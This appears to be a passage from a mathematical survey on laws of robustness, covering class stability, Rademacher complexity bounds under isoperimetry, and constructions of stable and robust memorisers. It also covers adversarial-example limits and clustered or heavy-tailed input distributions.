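1. Let A be the set of inputs at which f has a margin of at least S/2. If x is in A and f gives z a different label, x and z are at least S/2 apart. Their labels differ by 2, so on A the classifier has a Lipschitz constant of at most 4/S.
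2. The theorem of McShane and Kirszbraun extends f from A to the whole region without increasing this constant. The extensions are smooth functions, so Bubeck and Sellke's bound limits how well they fit random labels.
3. The margin is itself a function with Lipschitz constant 1, and its average is at least S. By isoperimetry, it falls below S/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−dS²/(8c)). A classifier and its extension therefore differ only on a rare set of inputs.
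4. Some classifier in F might still fit the coin flips at the training points in its own rare set. If there are k such points, they contribute about √k to the correlation, and the probability that k given points all fall in the rare set shrinks exponentially with k. A union bound over all classifiers and all 2ⁿ subsets of the training points gives a term of order (√c/S)(log|F| + n)/(n√d).

This last term is the largest because the probability of a large correlation decays only exponentially in the correlation's size, while a Gaussian tail decays exponentially in the square of the size. The union bound therefore introduces a factor of log|F| instead of √(log|F|).

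For the second part, von Berg and colleagues replace the extension with an explicit function. The signed distance of x is its margin multiplied by f(x), so its sign is f(x). Dividing the signed distance by S/2 and clipping the result at −1 and +1 gives a ramp that rises gradually across the boundary.

Although the classifier jumps at the boundary, its absolute difference from the ramp is continuous. This difference is 1 at the boundary, approached from either side, and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of S/2, so its Lipschitz constant is 2/S. Isoperimetry therefore keeps its average over the training points close to its average over the distribution, and the union bound now contributes only √log|F|. The average over the distribution is at most the probability of a margin below S/2, which is the third term of the bound.

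### Straight lines and the signed distance

The second part needs the signed distance to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. If two inputs x and y have the same label, this follows from the triangle inequality. If their labels differ, von Berg and colleagues follow the straight segment from x to y until the label changes. The margin at x is at most the length of the segment before the change, and the margin at y is at most the length after it, so the two margins add up to at most the distance from x to y.

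This argument requires the whole segment to lie in the region, so the region must be convex. Path-connectedness is not enough. For example, a region shaped like the letter C can have a label change at the back and different labels on its two tips. If the tips are 0.1 apart, each is the other's nearest differently labelled input, so their signed distances are 0.1 and −0.1, a difference of 0.2 over a distance of 0.1. The sphere, a standard example for isoperimetry, isn't convex either. If the equator separates the classes, the signed distances at the poles are √2 and −√2, a difference of 2√2, but the poles are only 2 apart.

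Liu and Hansen use the same segment argument, but for functions on all of d-dimensional space, where it is valid. On any other region, the argument needs an extra factor of 2. If x and y have different labels, each margin is at most the distance between them, so the signed distances differ by at most twice that distance. In the theorem, this has the same effect as replacing c with 4c, which changes the constants but not how the bound depends on n, d, S and |F|. The first part needs no change, because the unsigned margin has Lipschitz constant 1 on any region.

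### The law of robustness for classifiers

The corollary limits the stability of classifiers that fit below the smallest population error in the class, R_min. It keeps the assumptions of the second part and has these conditions:

- R_min is at least ε, since otherwise no training error could be ε below it.
- n is large enough that K/√n < ε/3 and √(2 log(2/δ)/n) < ε/2.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F with training error at most R_min − ε then satisfies

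S(f) < max{ (3K/ε) √( c log|F| / (nd) ), √( (8c/d) log(6K/ε) ) }

K is the constant K₂ from the theorem. The proof applies the theorem to the classifiers in F whose S is at least the right-hand side. This subset has Rademacher complexity at most ε/3, so the gap between population and training error is below ε for every classifier in it, and none can have a training error as low as R_min − ε.

For coin-flip labels, R_min is one half, and a perfect fit corresponds to ε = ½. If d is large and the classifier has S of order 1, the second term in the maximum is too small to matter, and the first requires

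log|F| ≥ ε²S²nd / (9K²c)

Since log|F| is proportional to the number of parameters at fixed precision, von Berg and colleagues conclude that a stable fit needs on the order of nd parameters. With 50,000 inputs in 784 dimensions, nd is about 39 million. The first part of the theorem would give only n√d, or 1.4 million. In a talk about the work, they listed this shortfall and the restriction to finite classes among their concerns.

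The corollary covers networks whose internal units are also discontinuous, such as quantised networks and spiking networks. Von Berg and colleagues also expect it to suit transformers, because self-attention does not in general have a finite Lipschitz constant.

### Infinite classes and co-stability

The theorem does not extend directly to real-valued parameters, because neighbouring parameter values can give opposite classifiers, as in the earlier example sign(w·tanh(x)) with w close to zero. Requiring high class stability does not exclude such classifiers, because each has a single boundary point and a large average margin, even though its score is close to zero everywhere.

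Von Berg and colleagues therefore measure how far the score is from zero. The co-stability S\*(g) of a score g is the average of |g(x)|, and the normalised co-stability is S\*(g)/L(g), where L(g) is the Lipschitz constant of g. Multiplying the score by 10 multiplies both S\*(g) and L(g) by 10, so the ratio stays the same. Since the margin at x is at least |g(x)|/L(g), the class stability is at least the normalised co-stability.

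S can be well above the normalised co-stability. With x uniform between −1 and 1, the scores x and tanh(10x) have the same sign everywhere, so they give the same classifier, with S = 0.5. The normalised co-stability is also 0.5 for the score x, but only about 0.09 for tanh(10x), because that score is steep at the boundary and flat elsewhere. Normalised co-stability therefore depends on the score as well as the classifier.

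The theorem for infinite classes assumes that the scores lie between −1 and 1, that all of them have a co-stability above S\* and a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and that p is at least n. As before, W is the size of the parameter region and J the sensitivity of the score to the parameters. For any grid precision r > 0,

Rad(F) ≤ K max{ 1/√n, (L/S\*) √( cp log(1 + 60WJ/r) / (nd) ), 2 exp( −dS\*²/(8cL²) ), Jr/S\* }

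The middle term has the same form as before, except that S\*/L replaces S and p times a logarithm replaces log|F|. The last term accounts for the classifiers between grid points. Setting r = S\*/(J√n) makes the last term equal to 1/√n, and S\* and J then affect the grid size only through the logarithm.

In the tanh example, the normalised co-stability is the same for every nonzero w, so it cannot distinguish the harmless scores from those near zero. The lower bound on S\* does so by excluding an interval of values around w = 0. Von Berg and colleagues also give a law of robustness for infinite classes, but their statement omits the term Jr/S\* and allows any r. The law needs the extra condition that r is small compared with S\*/J, because a very coarse grid would otherwise remove p from it.

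### How stable a balanced classifier can be

Von Berg and colleagues compare their bound with the one that uses only the number of functions. Ignoring constants, their bound is smaller only if S exceeds √(c/d), which they call a mild requirement in high dimensions. For Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions, √(c/d) is about 0.036, while two inputs are typically 1.4 apart.

Isoperimetry itself, however, keeps S close to this size for any classifier that uses both labels often. Let q be the probability of the label that f outputs less often. Then

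S(f) ≤ √(c/d) × ( √(2 log(2/q)) + √(2π) )

This follows from a short calculation with the signed distance s(x), on a convex region:

1. Let m be the average of s. The margin at x is |s(x)|, so S is at most |m| plus the average of |s(x) − m|.
2. By isoperimetry, |s(x) − m| is at least t with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2c)). Integrating over t shows that its average is at most √(2πc/d).
3. Suppose m is positive. Wherever f outputs −1, s is zero or negative and so at least m below its average. This happens with probability at least q, so q ≤ 2 exp(−dm²/(2c)), and m is at most √(c/d) × √(2 log(2/q)). If m is negative, the same argument works with the labels exchanged.

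A variant needs no straight segments. The margin is the sum of two distances, one to the inputs labelled +1 and one to the inputs labelled −1, because one of the two is always zero. Each distance has Lipschitz constant 1 on any region and vanishes on one of the classes, so step 3 limits the averages of both:

S(f) ≤ √(c/d) × ( √(2 log(2/q)) + √(2 log(2/(1−q))) )

The second root is at most 1.67, which is smaller than √(2π) ≈ 2.51. The first inequality therefore holds on non-convex regions too.

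If f outputs both labels equally often, the first inequality gives S ≤ 4.2√(c/d) and the second gives S ≤ 3.3√(c/d). Neither bound depends on the training labels, the number of parameters or the training method.

For Gaussian inputs, the exact maximum follows from a result in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018). The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that half-spaces grow least among sets of equal probability. A classifier with a flat boundary therefore has the largest average margin for its value of q. With variance 1/d in each coordinate and equally common labels, that average is √(2/(πd)), or about 0.028 in 784 dimensions. Half-spaces through the centre of a unit sphere give almost exactly the same value.

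The following values are for 784 dimensions and c = 1:

| Share of the rarer label, q | Largest S for Gaussian inputs | Limit on S from the first inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.028 | 0.149 |
| 10% | 0.049 | 0.177 |
| 1% | 0.083 | 0.206 |
| 0.1% | 0.110 | 0.229 |
| One in a million | 0.170 | 0.282 |

When the labels are balanced, the general limit is several times the Gaussian maximum, so the limit's constants are not the best possible for Gaussian inputs. Both columns rise very slowly as the rarer label becomes rarer.

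### Related limits on adversarial robustness

Limits of this kind are well known in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to change a classifier's prediction. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, obtained almost the same formula for the average distance from the inputs of one true class to the nearest input that the classifier does not assign to that class. If the classifier's error rate on the class is e, the distance is at most

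σ × ( √(2 log(1/e)) + √(π/2) )

where σ measures the spread of the class and corresponds to √(c/d). (The formal theorem omits the 2 under the first root, but the paper's summary includes it and the proof requires it.) The result covers log-concave distributions and surfaces with positive curvature, such as spheres. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) gives a more general theorem, in which any sufficiently strong concentration of the inputs forces the average robustness of a classifier to be small.

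Balanced classifiers can be far below the upper limit. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard that divides the space into unit cubes with alternating labels. For Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in each of 100 coordinates, a well-chosen step of length 0.05 changes the checkerboard's label at more than 99% of inputs, compared with about 4% for a half-space through the centre. The average margin is at most 0.01 for the checkerboard and about 0.8 for the half-space. The two differ in class stability, but both values are below √(c/d), which is 1 at this scale, so the Rademacher bound doesn't improve on counting functions for either.

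Random noise may rarely change the prediction even when S is small. For a half-space with balanced labels and Gaussian inputs of length about 1 in 784 dimensions, a change of length 0.1 in the worst direction can reverse the label of about 99.5% of inputs. Gaussian noise of the same typical length reverses only about 3%, because it spreads over all 784 directions and only the direction perpendicular to the boundary affects the label.

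Experiments on photographs show a similar difference. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR10 classes. For a typical pair, an adversarial change reversed the prediction on about 90% of test images. On each of those images, they then tried 2,000 random changes up to twice the size of the adversarial one. At least one random change reversed the prediction on only 0.17% of these images.

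The limit on S may not apply to real images, because it assumes a single isoperimetric distribution. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data concentrate on sets of small volume, and photographs may well do so. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues reduced the same images to several resolutions and found that the volume occupied by each class shrank exponentially as the resolution increased. We can therefore conclude little about such images from theorems that assume a spread-out distribution. Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to find at higher resolutions, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had concluded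 that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

### Which classifiers the law constrains

On inputs that do satisfy isoperimetry, the limit on S means that we learn little about balanced classifiers from the law of robustness. For random labels, ε is at most ½, and the constant K from the proof is larger than 1. The second term in the corollary's maximum is therefore at least √(8 log 12) × √(c/d), or about 4.46√(c/d). But by the second of the two inequalities above, every classifier that outputs each label on at least 1% of inputs has S below 4.45√(c/d). It therefore satisfies the corollary's conclusion for any training data, even if it has memorised random labels. For Gaussian inputs, the corollary can exclude only classifiers that output one of the labels on fewer than about four in a million inputs.

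The conclusion that p must be of order nd also depends on S being of order 1. For a balanced classifier, the first inequality allows S to be at most 4.2√(c/d). At that value, the factor d cancels from the requirement on log|F|, which becomes a multiple of n. At fixed precision, a class needs a number of parameters of order n to fit random labels, whether or not it does so stably.

The Rademacher bound has the same weakness when used to guarantee generalisation. Its third term is below 1 only if S exceeds about 2.35√(c/d), which for Gaussian inputs requires q to be below 1%. If the true labels are balanced, a classifier that gives 99% of inputs the same label is wrong at least 49% of the time. For Gaussian inputs with balanced labels, the bound is therefore informative only for classifiers that do hardly better than guessing. If the inputs come from several separate clusters, a balanced classifier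 can have a much larger S, which makes the theorem more informative.

The law does constrain memorisers that are nearly constant. One such classifier outputs +1 everywhere except in a small ball around each training point labelled −1. On Gaussian inputs in high dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside a ball, and the nearest ball is usually at a distance of order 1. The classifier therefore has S of order 1 and still memorises every label. Describing it takes the d coordinates of about n/2 centres, or roughly nd/2 numbers. By the corollary, unless log|F| is also of order nd, a finite class F has only a small probability of containing a classifier that fits random labels this stably.

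## Stable memorisers that can be built, and their size

There are several ways to build a stable memoriser, such as placing small balls around the training points, and all of them need those points to be well apart. These constructions show how many parameters are enough for stable memorisation, while the laws of robustness show how many are necessary.

### One bump per training point

Bubeck and Sellke use a smooth bump function g, which equals 1 at distance 0 and falls to 0 at distance 1. They put one bump at each training point and multiply it by the label:

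f(x) = y₁ g(‖x − x₁‖) + … + yₙ g(‖x − xₙ‖)

If the training points are all at least 1 apart, only the i-th bump is nonzero at xᵢ, so f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for any labels. The model stores the d coordinates and the label of each of the n points, so it has n(d+1) parameters.

Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are usually about √2 apart. Among n such points in d dimensions, the chance that any two are less than 1 apart falls exponentially with d, as long as n grows no faster than a power of d. For 50,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the chance is below 10⁻⁵⁰.

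The Lipschitz constant is easiest to check for narrower bumps that fall linearly from 1 to 0 over a distance of ½. These bumps don't overlap, so the function has slope 2 inside each bump and is zero elsewhere. This gives L = 2 for any n and d.

The extension theorem of McShane and Kirszbraun gives the same L without bumps. For a single output, McShane's version sets f(x) to the smallest of the n values yᵢ + 2‖x − xᵢ‖, which uses the same n(d+1) numbers. By the law of robustness, a function this smooth needs about nd parameters to fit random labels on such inputs, so neither construction can be much smaller.

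### Fewer parameters, steeper bumps

To make the model smaller, Bubeck and Sellke store fewer coordinates per point:

1. They choose a k-dimensional subspace in advance and project every input onto it.
2. The projection shrinks the distance between two random points by a factor of about √(k/d).
3. They put bumps around the projected points, with the radius reduced by the same factor. The model now has about p = nk parameters, and L is about √(d/k).

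Since k = p/n, this L equals √(nd/p), the same rate as in the law of robustness. k must be at least about log n, because in fewer dimensions some projected points almost coincide. The construction therefore covers model sizes from about n log n to nd.

For 50,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, projecting to 100 dimensions reduces the parameters from 50 million to 5 million. The closest pair is about 1.27 apart before the projection and about 0.27 after it. If each bump's radius is half the smallest distance, L rises from about 1.6 to about 7.4.

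### A two-layer network

Shmalo built a smooth memoriser in the form of an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 2n neurons. The inputs lie on the unit sphere, and any two training points have an inner product between −1/8 and 1/8. The network computes

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ r(xᵢ·x), where r(u) = 4 max(0, u − ¾) − 4 max(0, u − 1)

The i-th term is zero except on the cap of the sphere where xᵢ·x is above ¾, and it equals yᵢ at xᵢ. The proof that L is below 5 has three steps:

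1. The caps don't overlap. If x were in the caps of both xᵢ and xⱼ, then (xᵢ + xⱼ)·x would exceed 3/2. But xᵢ + xⱼ has squared length at most 2 + 2/8 = 9/4, so this product is at most 3/2.
2. Moving along the sphere inside a cap changes f at a rate of at most 4√(1 − (¾)²) = √7, or about 2.65.
3. The path along the sphere between two points is at most π/2 times as long as the straight line, so L is at most √7 × π/2, or about 4.2.

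Random points meet the condition on inner products with high probability once d is a sufficiently large multiple of log n. For 50,000 points, about 2,800 dimensions are enough. On the sphere, xᵢ·x never exceeds 1, so the second neuron of each pair always outputs zero and n neurons are enough. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured this size for two-layer networks. Shmalo leaves open whether narrower two-layer networks can match the trade-off that projection achieves.

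### Two memorisers of the same labels

Two classifiers that memorise the same coin-flip labels can have very different class stability, S. Suppose again that the training set is 50,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions.

One is the classifier that outputs +1 except in balls around the training points labelled −1, here with a radius of ½. The nearest of the 25,000 or so minus points is typically about 1.32 from a new input, so the nearest ball is about 0.82 away and S is about 0.82. If d grows while n stays fixed, this approaches √2 − ½, or about 0.91. (These figures allow changes that leave the sphere. Von Berg and colleagues measure margins within the input region, and if that region is the sphere itself, the limit is about 1.02.)

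The other classifier gives each input the label of its nearest training point. It outputs each label on about half of the sphere, so S is at most about 0.8/√d, or 0.025. S is actually only about 0.01, because the closest plus point and the closest minus point are usually almost equally far from a new input.

| | Balls around minus points | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0 | 0 |
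| Smallest margin at a training point | 0.50 | about 0.64 |
| Class stability, S | about 0.82 | about 0.01 |
| Share of new inputs labelled −1 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | about half |

The ball classifier can fit real labels in the same way. If half of all inputs belong to each class, it has zero training error and a high S but misclassifies half of all new inputs, because it outputs +1 almost everywhere. A high S and a perfect fit therefore don't guarantee low error on new inputs unless the class of functions is also limited in size. Von Berg and colleagues' bound includes such a limit through the term log|F|.

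Shrinking the balls to a radius of one millionth raises S to about 1.32 but reduces the margin at every minus point to one millionth. The nearest-neighbour rule has larger margins at the training points, although its S is much smaller.

### Robust memorisation

Research on robust memorisation concerns the margins at the training points. A network robustly memorises a dataset with radius μ if it gives the correct label throughout a ball of radius μ around every training point. Kim and colleagues state their results in terms of the ratio

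ρ = μ / (half the smallest distance between differently labelled points)

If ρ is above 1, balls with different labels overlap, so robust memorisation is impossible. Rescaling all the inputs leaves ρ unchanged. In the example above, the ball classifier has a ρ of about 0.8, and the nearest-neighbour rule works for any ρ below 1.

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) showed that keeping the label constant on a large ball around each point requires a richer class of functions than memorising the points alone. A class that can robustly memorise any n separated points in d dimensions has a VC dimension of at least order nd, whereas some networks that memorise n points without robustness have a VC dimension of only order n log n.

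The factor d already appears with two training points. Let v be a vector with d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and give v the label +1 and −v the label −1. The two points are 2√d apart, so balls of radius √(d−1) around them do not overlap. The unit vector eⱼ, with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, lies at distance √(d−1) from v if vⱼ is +1 and from −v if vⱼ is −1. With balls of this radius, the label of eⱼ must therefore equal vⱼ. Since v can be any pattern of signs, the class can label e₁, …, e_d in every possible way. With n/2 such pairs placed far apart, the class shatters nd/2 points.

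In this example, ρ is √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9995 in 1,000 dimensions. For smaller ρ, Kim and colleagues obtained a VC dimension of at least order n/(1 − ρ²). The VC dimension of ReLU networks is at most of order p², so p must be at least of order √(nd) for ρ close to 1.

They also proved that the first layer must have at least about ρ²d neurons if n is larger than d. In the simplest version of the proof, the training points e₁, …, e_d have one label and the origin has the other. Half the distance between differently labelled points is ½, so the balls have radius ρ/2.

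1. If the first layer has m neurons, it ignores all movement within some subspace of at least d − m dimensions.
2. The squared distances of e₁, …, e_d from this subspace add up to at most m, so some eⱼ is within √(m/d) of it.
3. If that distance is below ρ, the ball around eⱼ and the ball around the origin contain two inputs that differ only by a movement the layer ignores. The network gives both the same output, although their labels should differ.
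4. Hence √(m/d) is at least ρ, and m is at least ρ²d.

Without robustness, a single neuron separates these points, with a margin of 1/(2√d).

### How large the networks have to be

Combining the two arguments, Kim and colleagues showed that a network architecture that can robustly memorise every dataset of n points needs at least

p ≥ constant × [ (ρ² min{n, d} + 1) d + min{ 1/√(1 − ρ²), √d } √n ]

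In the other direction, they constructed networks with the following numbers of parameters, up to logarithmic factors and an additional d for the input weights:

- √n if ρ is at most 1/(5n√d)
- n d^(1/4) √ρ if ρ is between that value and 1/(5√d), provided that the prediction may be wrong on an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball
- n d² ρ⁴ for larger ρ.

Like the bumps, these constructions rely on projection. Projecting to k dimensions shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(k/d) but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged. The projected balls stay apart only if ρ is at most about √(k/d), so k has to be at least about ρ²d. For small ρ, about log n dimensions are enough. The network then divides the projected space into a grid and memorises one label per occupied cell, using the √n construction of Vardi and colleagues.

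The upper bounds improve on two earlier results. *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate, so the balls are boxes. For each training point, the network computes a function that equals the point's label inside the point's box and is at most zero in every box with a different label. The output is the largest of these n functions. The construction works for every ρ below 1 and has (n−1)(12d+5) + 2 nonzero parameters, or about 600 million for 50,000 points in 1,000 dimensions. Some parameters grow without limit as ρ approaches 1. A second construction, for two classes, avoids this by controlling the Lipschitz constant, but the number of parameters grows by an extra factor of log d.

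Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, studied networks narrower than d. They proved that the width must grow like log n to keep the radius fixed as n grows, and that this width is enough when the radius is small. For a fixed width k, the largest possible radius shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/k). A network of width 12, such as the one Vardi and colleagues built, therefore cannot keep a fixed radius as n grows. With the theorem's constant, however, this limit applies to width 12 only above about 10²² training points.

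For 50,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, Kim and colleagues' bounds give these sizes, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| ρ | Parameters needed | Parameters sufficient | Of these, nonzero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 1,200 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 3.1 billion | 12.5 million |

For larger balls, the lower and upper bounds are far apart, partly because the upper bound counts weights that are zero. Deep constructions of this kind pass the input's coordinates from layer to layer, and most of the weights in those layers are zero. Counting only nonzero parameters reduces the sufficient number from nd²ρ⁴ to ndρ². The argument about the first layer doesn't apply to that count, so the only remaining lower bound is the weaker one from the VC dimension. When d is about as large as n or larger, Kim and colleagues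 found that their upper and lower bounds on all parameters agree up to logarithmic factors for every ρ. At a fixed ρ, the number of parameters needed is then about nd.

### Robust memorisation of random inputs

The lower bounds above come from specially arranged points. For random inputs that satisfy isoperimetry with constant c, an argument like Bubeck and Sellke's for a single function gives a bound. It assumes that f is defined on the whole space and must be correct throughout a ball of radius μ around every training point.

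1. Let A₊ be the set of inputs x for which f outputs +1 throughout the ball of radius μ around x, and define A₋ in the same way for −1. Any point of A₊ is at least 2μ from any point of A₋, since otherwise their midpoint would lie in both balls and need both labels.
2. Consider the distance from x to A₊, capped at 2μ. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals 0 on A₊ and 2μ on A₋. At least one of these values is μ or more from the function's average, so A₊ or A₋ has probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/(2c)).
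3. With coin-flip labels, about half of the training points have to fall in this rare set. Apart from a factor of about 2^(n/2), the probability of this is at most about exp(−ndμ²/(4c)).

A union bound shows that a finite class F is unlikely to contain a robust memoriser unless log|F| is at least about ndμ²/(4c). With d = 1,000, c = 1 and μ = ½, this is about 62n, compared with 0.69n for memorising without a margin. At fixed precision, the number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to ndμ². This scaling has the same form as Kim and colleagues' count of nonzero parameters.

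Unlike the law based on S, this bound also constrains balanced classifiers such as the nearest-neighbour rule.

### Finding a robust memoriser

Training may fail to find a robust memoriser even if one exists. Yu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with a single hidden layer of two neurons can robustly memorise a given dataset. Finding a robust memoriser can be easy if the network is larger, since the construction Yu and colleagues give takes only polynomial time.

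In practice, people use adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the training inputs to raise the error and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Gao and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently wide networks, this procedure brings the training loss on the altered inputs close to the lowest worst-case loss available near the initial weights. Their proof that this lowest loss is small needed networks whose width can grow exponentially with d. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) proved that, for well-separated data, a two-layer ReLU network whose width is only polynomial in d, n and 1/ε can reach a worst-case training loss of ε with weights close to their random initial values.

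## Inputs in clusters and inputs with heavier tails

The proofs that stable memorisation takes about nd parameters assume isoperimetry, under which a smooth function is nearly constant over the inputs. Inputs commonly violate this assumption by falling into separate clusters, so that a smooth function can take a different value on each. They can also violate it by having a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian, so that a smooth function is far from its average more often. A few clusters change the result very little, but a very large number of them removes the factor d. Heavier tails weaken the guarantee for large models.

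### Two distant clusters

Suppose that the inputs have d = 1,000 dimensions, and that half come from a Gaussian centred at −5 on the first axis and half from one centred at 5, both with variance 1/d in each coordinate. Two inputs from the same cluster are then about 1.4 apart, while the cluster centres are 10 apart. The first coordinate is a function with Lipschitz constant 1, but its value is almost always close to −5 or 5, far from its average of zero. Isoperimetry would therefore hold only with a constant c above 17,000. Since c is then larger than d, the dimension no longer strengthens the lower bound √(nd/(cp)) on the Lipschitz constant.

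The classifier that outputs the sign of the first coordinate uses both labels equally often and has a class stability S of about 5. For just one of these Gaussians, no balanced classifier has an S above about 0.025. But separating the clusters does not help to memorise random labels. Each cluster contains thousands of examples with each label, so this classifier gets about half of the labels wrong.

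Bubeck and Sellke proved their law of robustness for mixtures of k clusters, each of which satisfies isoperimetry with constant c. Their proof treats each cluster separately:

1. Fix the cluster that each training point comes from. The points are still independent, and although they no longer share one distribution, the argument doesn't need them to.
2. Split f(xᵢ) into the average of f over the cluster of xᵢ and the deviation from that average. Isoperimetry within the cluster limits the deviation to about L√(c/d), so the deviations fit the noise no better than they would with a single cluster.
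3. What remains is a function with one constant value per cluster. To fit coin flips as well as possible, it gives each cluster the majority label of its training points. In a cluster with m points, the majority label typically leads by about √m. Added up over k clusters, these leads are at most about √(nk), which is a share √(k/n) of the n examples.

The resulting bound for a finite class F of functions with values between −1 and 1 is

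Rad(F) ≤ constant × max( √(k/n), L √( c log|F| / (nd) ) )

Only the first term has changed, from 1/√n to √(k/n). With 50,000 examples in 100 equal clusters, the majority rule gets about 48% of the random labels wrong. With four examples per cluster it gets 31% wrong, and with one it gets none wrong. The number of clusters therefore has to stay well below n.

The formal condition in the law of robustness is 10⁴ k log(8k/δ) ≤ nε², where ε is again the margin below the noise level and δ is the probability of failure. This is much stricter than the majority rule suggests. For a perfect fit to coin flips with δ = 0.01, the condition allows at most 13 clusters in a training set the size of ImageNet (1.28 million examples), and 50,000 examples are too few even for one cluster. Where the condition holds, the minimum L is the same as for a single cluster. If we ignore constants and logarithms, memorising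 coin flips on 50,000 points from the two Gaussians with L of order 1 therefore takes about 50 million parameters.

The law uses one constant c for all clusters, so a single widely spread cluster weakens it for the whole dataset. According to Peter, the companion manuscript *A modular law of robustness* replaces this largest constant with a weighted average over clusters. If 90% of the inputs come from clusters with c = 1 and 10% from a cluster with c = 100, the average is 10.9, and the minimum L is about three times higher than with c = 100. An average is natural because each training point adds its own variance to the sum in step 2, so each cluster's constant is weighted by its share of the points.

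### Stability within each cluster

For yes-or-no classifiers, von Berg and colleagues mention in a footnote that their framework extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, but do not write out the theorem. The extension needs some care because class stability is an average over all inputs, and one cluster can dominate that average.

In the example with two Gaussians, a classifier can output +1 wherever the first coordinate is below 4 and fit the coin flips in the right-hand cluster, however unstable that makes it there. Inputs in the left-hand cluster are about 9 or more from any input labelled −1, so S is at least about 4.5. The classifier also gets about 75% of the random labels right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A class that contains such a classifier for most labellings needs a log|F| of only order n, because the right-hand cluster has 25,000 labels of one bit each.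 A large overall S therefore doesn't rule out fitting a substantial part of the noise with a small model.

The theorem does extend if the average margin has to exceed S in every cluster separately. The proof with the ramp function then works as before, and the bound becomes

Rad(F) ≤ constant × max{ √(k/n), (√c/S) √( log|F| / (nd) ), exp( −dS²/(8c) ) }

The limit for balanced classifiers implies that a classifier with an S of order 1 in a high-dimensional cluster gives nearly all inputs in that cluster the same label. The bound therefore covers classifiers that label almost every input according to its cluster. Such a classifier can be accurate if the true categories follow the clusters. In the two-cluster example with S = 1 and log|F| = 10n, the largest term in the bound is 0.1, ignoring constants.

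A classifier that memorises all the labels cannot benefit from the average in the same way. Every new input has a training point with the opposite label about 1.3 away in its own cluster, so the distance between the clusters doesn't contribute to S. If S is of order 1, the average margin must be of order 1 in at least one cluster. That cluster has about n/2 random labels, and fitting them this stably requires log|F| of order nd/2. Splitting the inputs into two clusters therefore reduces the log|F| required for full memorisation by at most a constant factor.

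### More clusters than training points

The number of clusters can also exceed n, with each cluster shrunk to a single point. For example, 500,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions are almost certainly all more than 1 apart. We call these points sites and draw each input at random from them. The training set has n = 50,000 examples with coin-flip labels.

A model with one parameter per site can memorise almost all of these labels smoothly:

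1. Put a linear bump of radius ½ at every site, as in the construction with one bump per training point.
2. Multiply the bump at site j by an adjustable parameter wⱼ between −1 and 1. For any choice of the parameters, the sum of the bumps has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.
3. Set wⱼ to the label of the training example at site j. Parameters of sites that do not occur in the training set can have any value.

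The model fits every labelling in which examples at the same site have the same label. Some sites occur more than once in the training set and get conflicting random labels, so no classifier can fit about 2.4% of the examples. The Rademacher complexity of the class is therefore about 0.95. If every wⱼ is −1 or +1, the sign of the sum has a margin of at least ½ at every site, so S is at least ½ even when the labels are balanced.

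This takes k = 500,000 parameters, or ten per training example, whereas the law for isoperimetric inputs would require about nd = 50 million. Each parameter needs only one bit, so the model doesn't depend on very precise parameters. It needs fewer parameters because the possible inputs are known in advance. A bump model for Gaussian inputs has to store the d coordinates of each training point, because nobody can predict where the points will fall. Here the 500,000 locations are a fixed part of the model, and training only sets a label for each.

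Each site satisfies isoperimetry with any c above zero, because every function is constant on a single point. The input distribution is therefore a mixture of isoperimetric clusters, and the only condition it violates is the limit on the number of clusters. The same 500,000 parameters are still enough if we replace each site with a narrow Gaussian cluster and give the bumps flat tops, so the example does not depend on inputs repeating exactly.

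About 90% of new inputs come from sites that do not occur in the training set, and the training labels do not constrain the parameters for those sites. The real labels may follow a pattern that a good training procedure would find, but a guarantee based only on the classifier's stability cannot show this, because the class contains stable classifiers with every possible labelling of the unseen sites. Any theorem that stable memorisation requires about nd parameters must therefore include an assumption that excludes distributions like this one. Feldman's data model, in which many subpopulations occur only once in the training set, has the same structure.

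### Exponential instead of Gaussian tails

Isoperimetry can also fail within a single cluster. A Laplace variable with scale s has a density proportional to exp(−|u|/s), which has heavier tails than a Gaussian density. Its absolute value exceeds 10s about once in 22,000 draws, while a Gaussian variable falls more than 10 standard deviations from its mean less than once in 10²² draws. Inputs with d independent Laplace coordinates of scale 1/√d do not satisfy isoperimetry for any finite c, because the first coordinate is a smooth function of the input and its tails are too heavy.

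They do satisfy a weaker condition, which Peter calls exponential concentration. For every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −√d t / (√c L) )

For the Laplace inputs, c = 36. The deviations of f are still of order L√(c/d), but large ones are more common than under isoperimetry.

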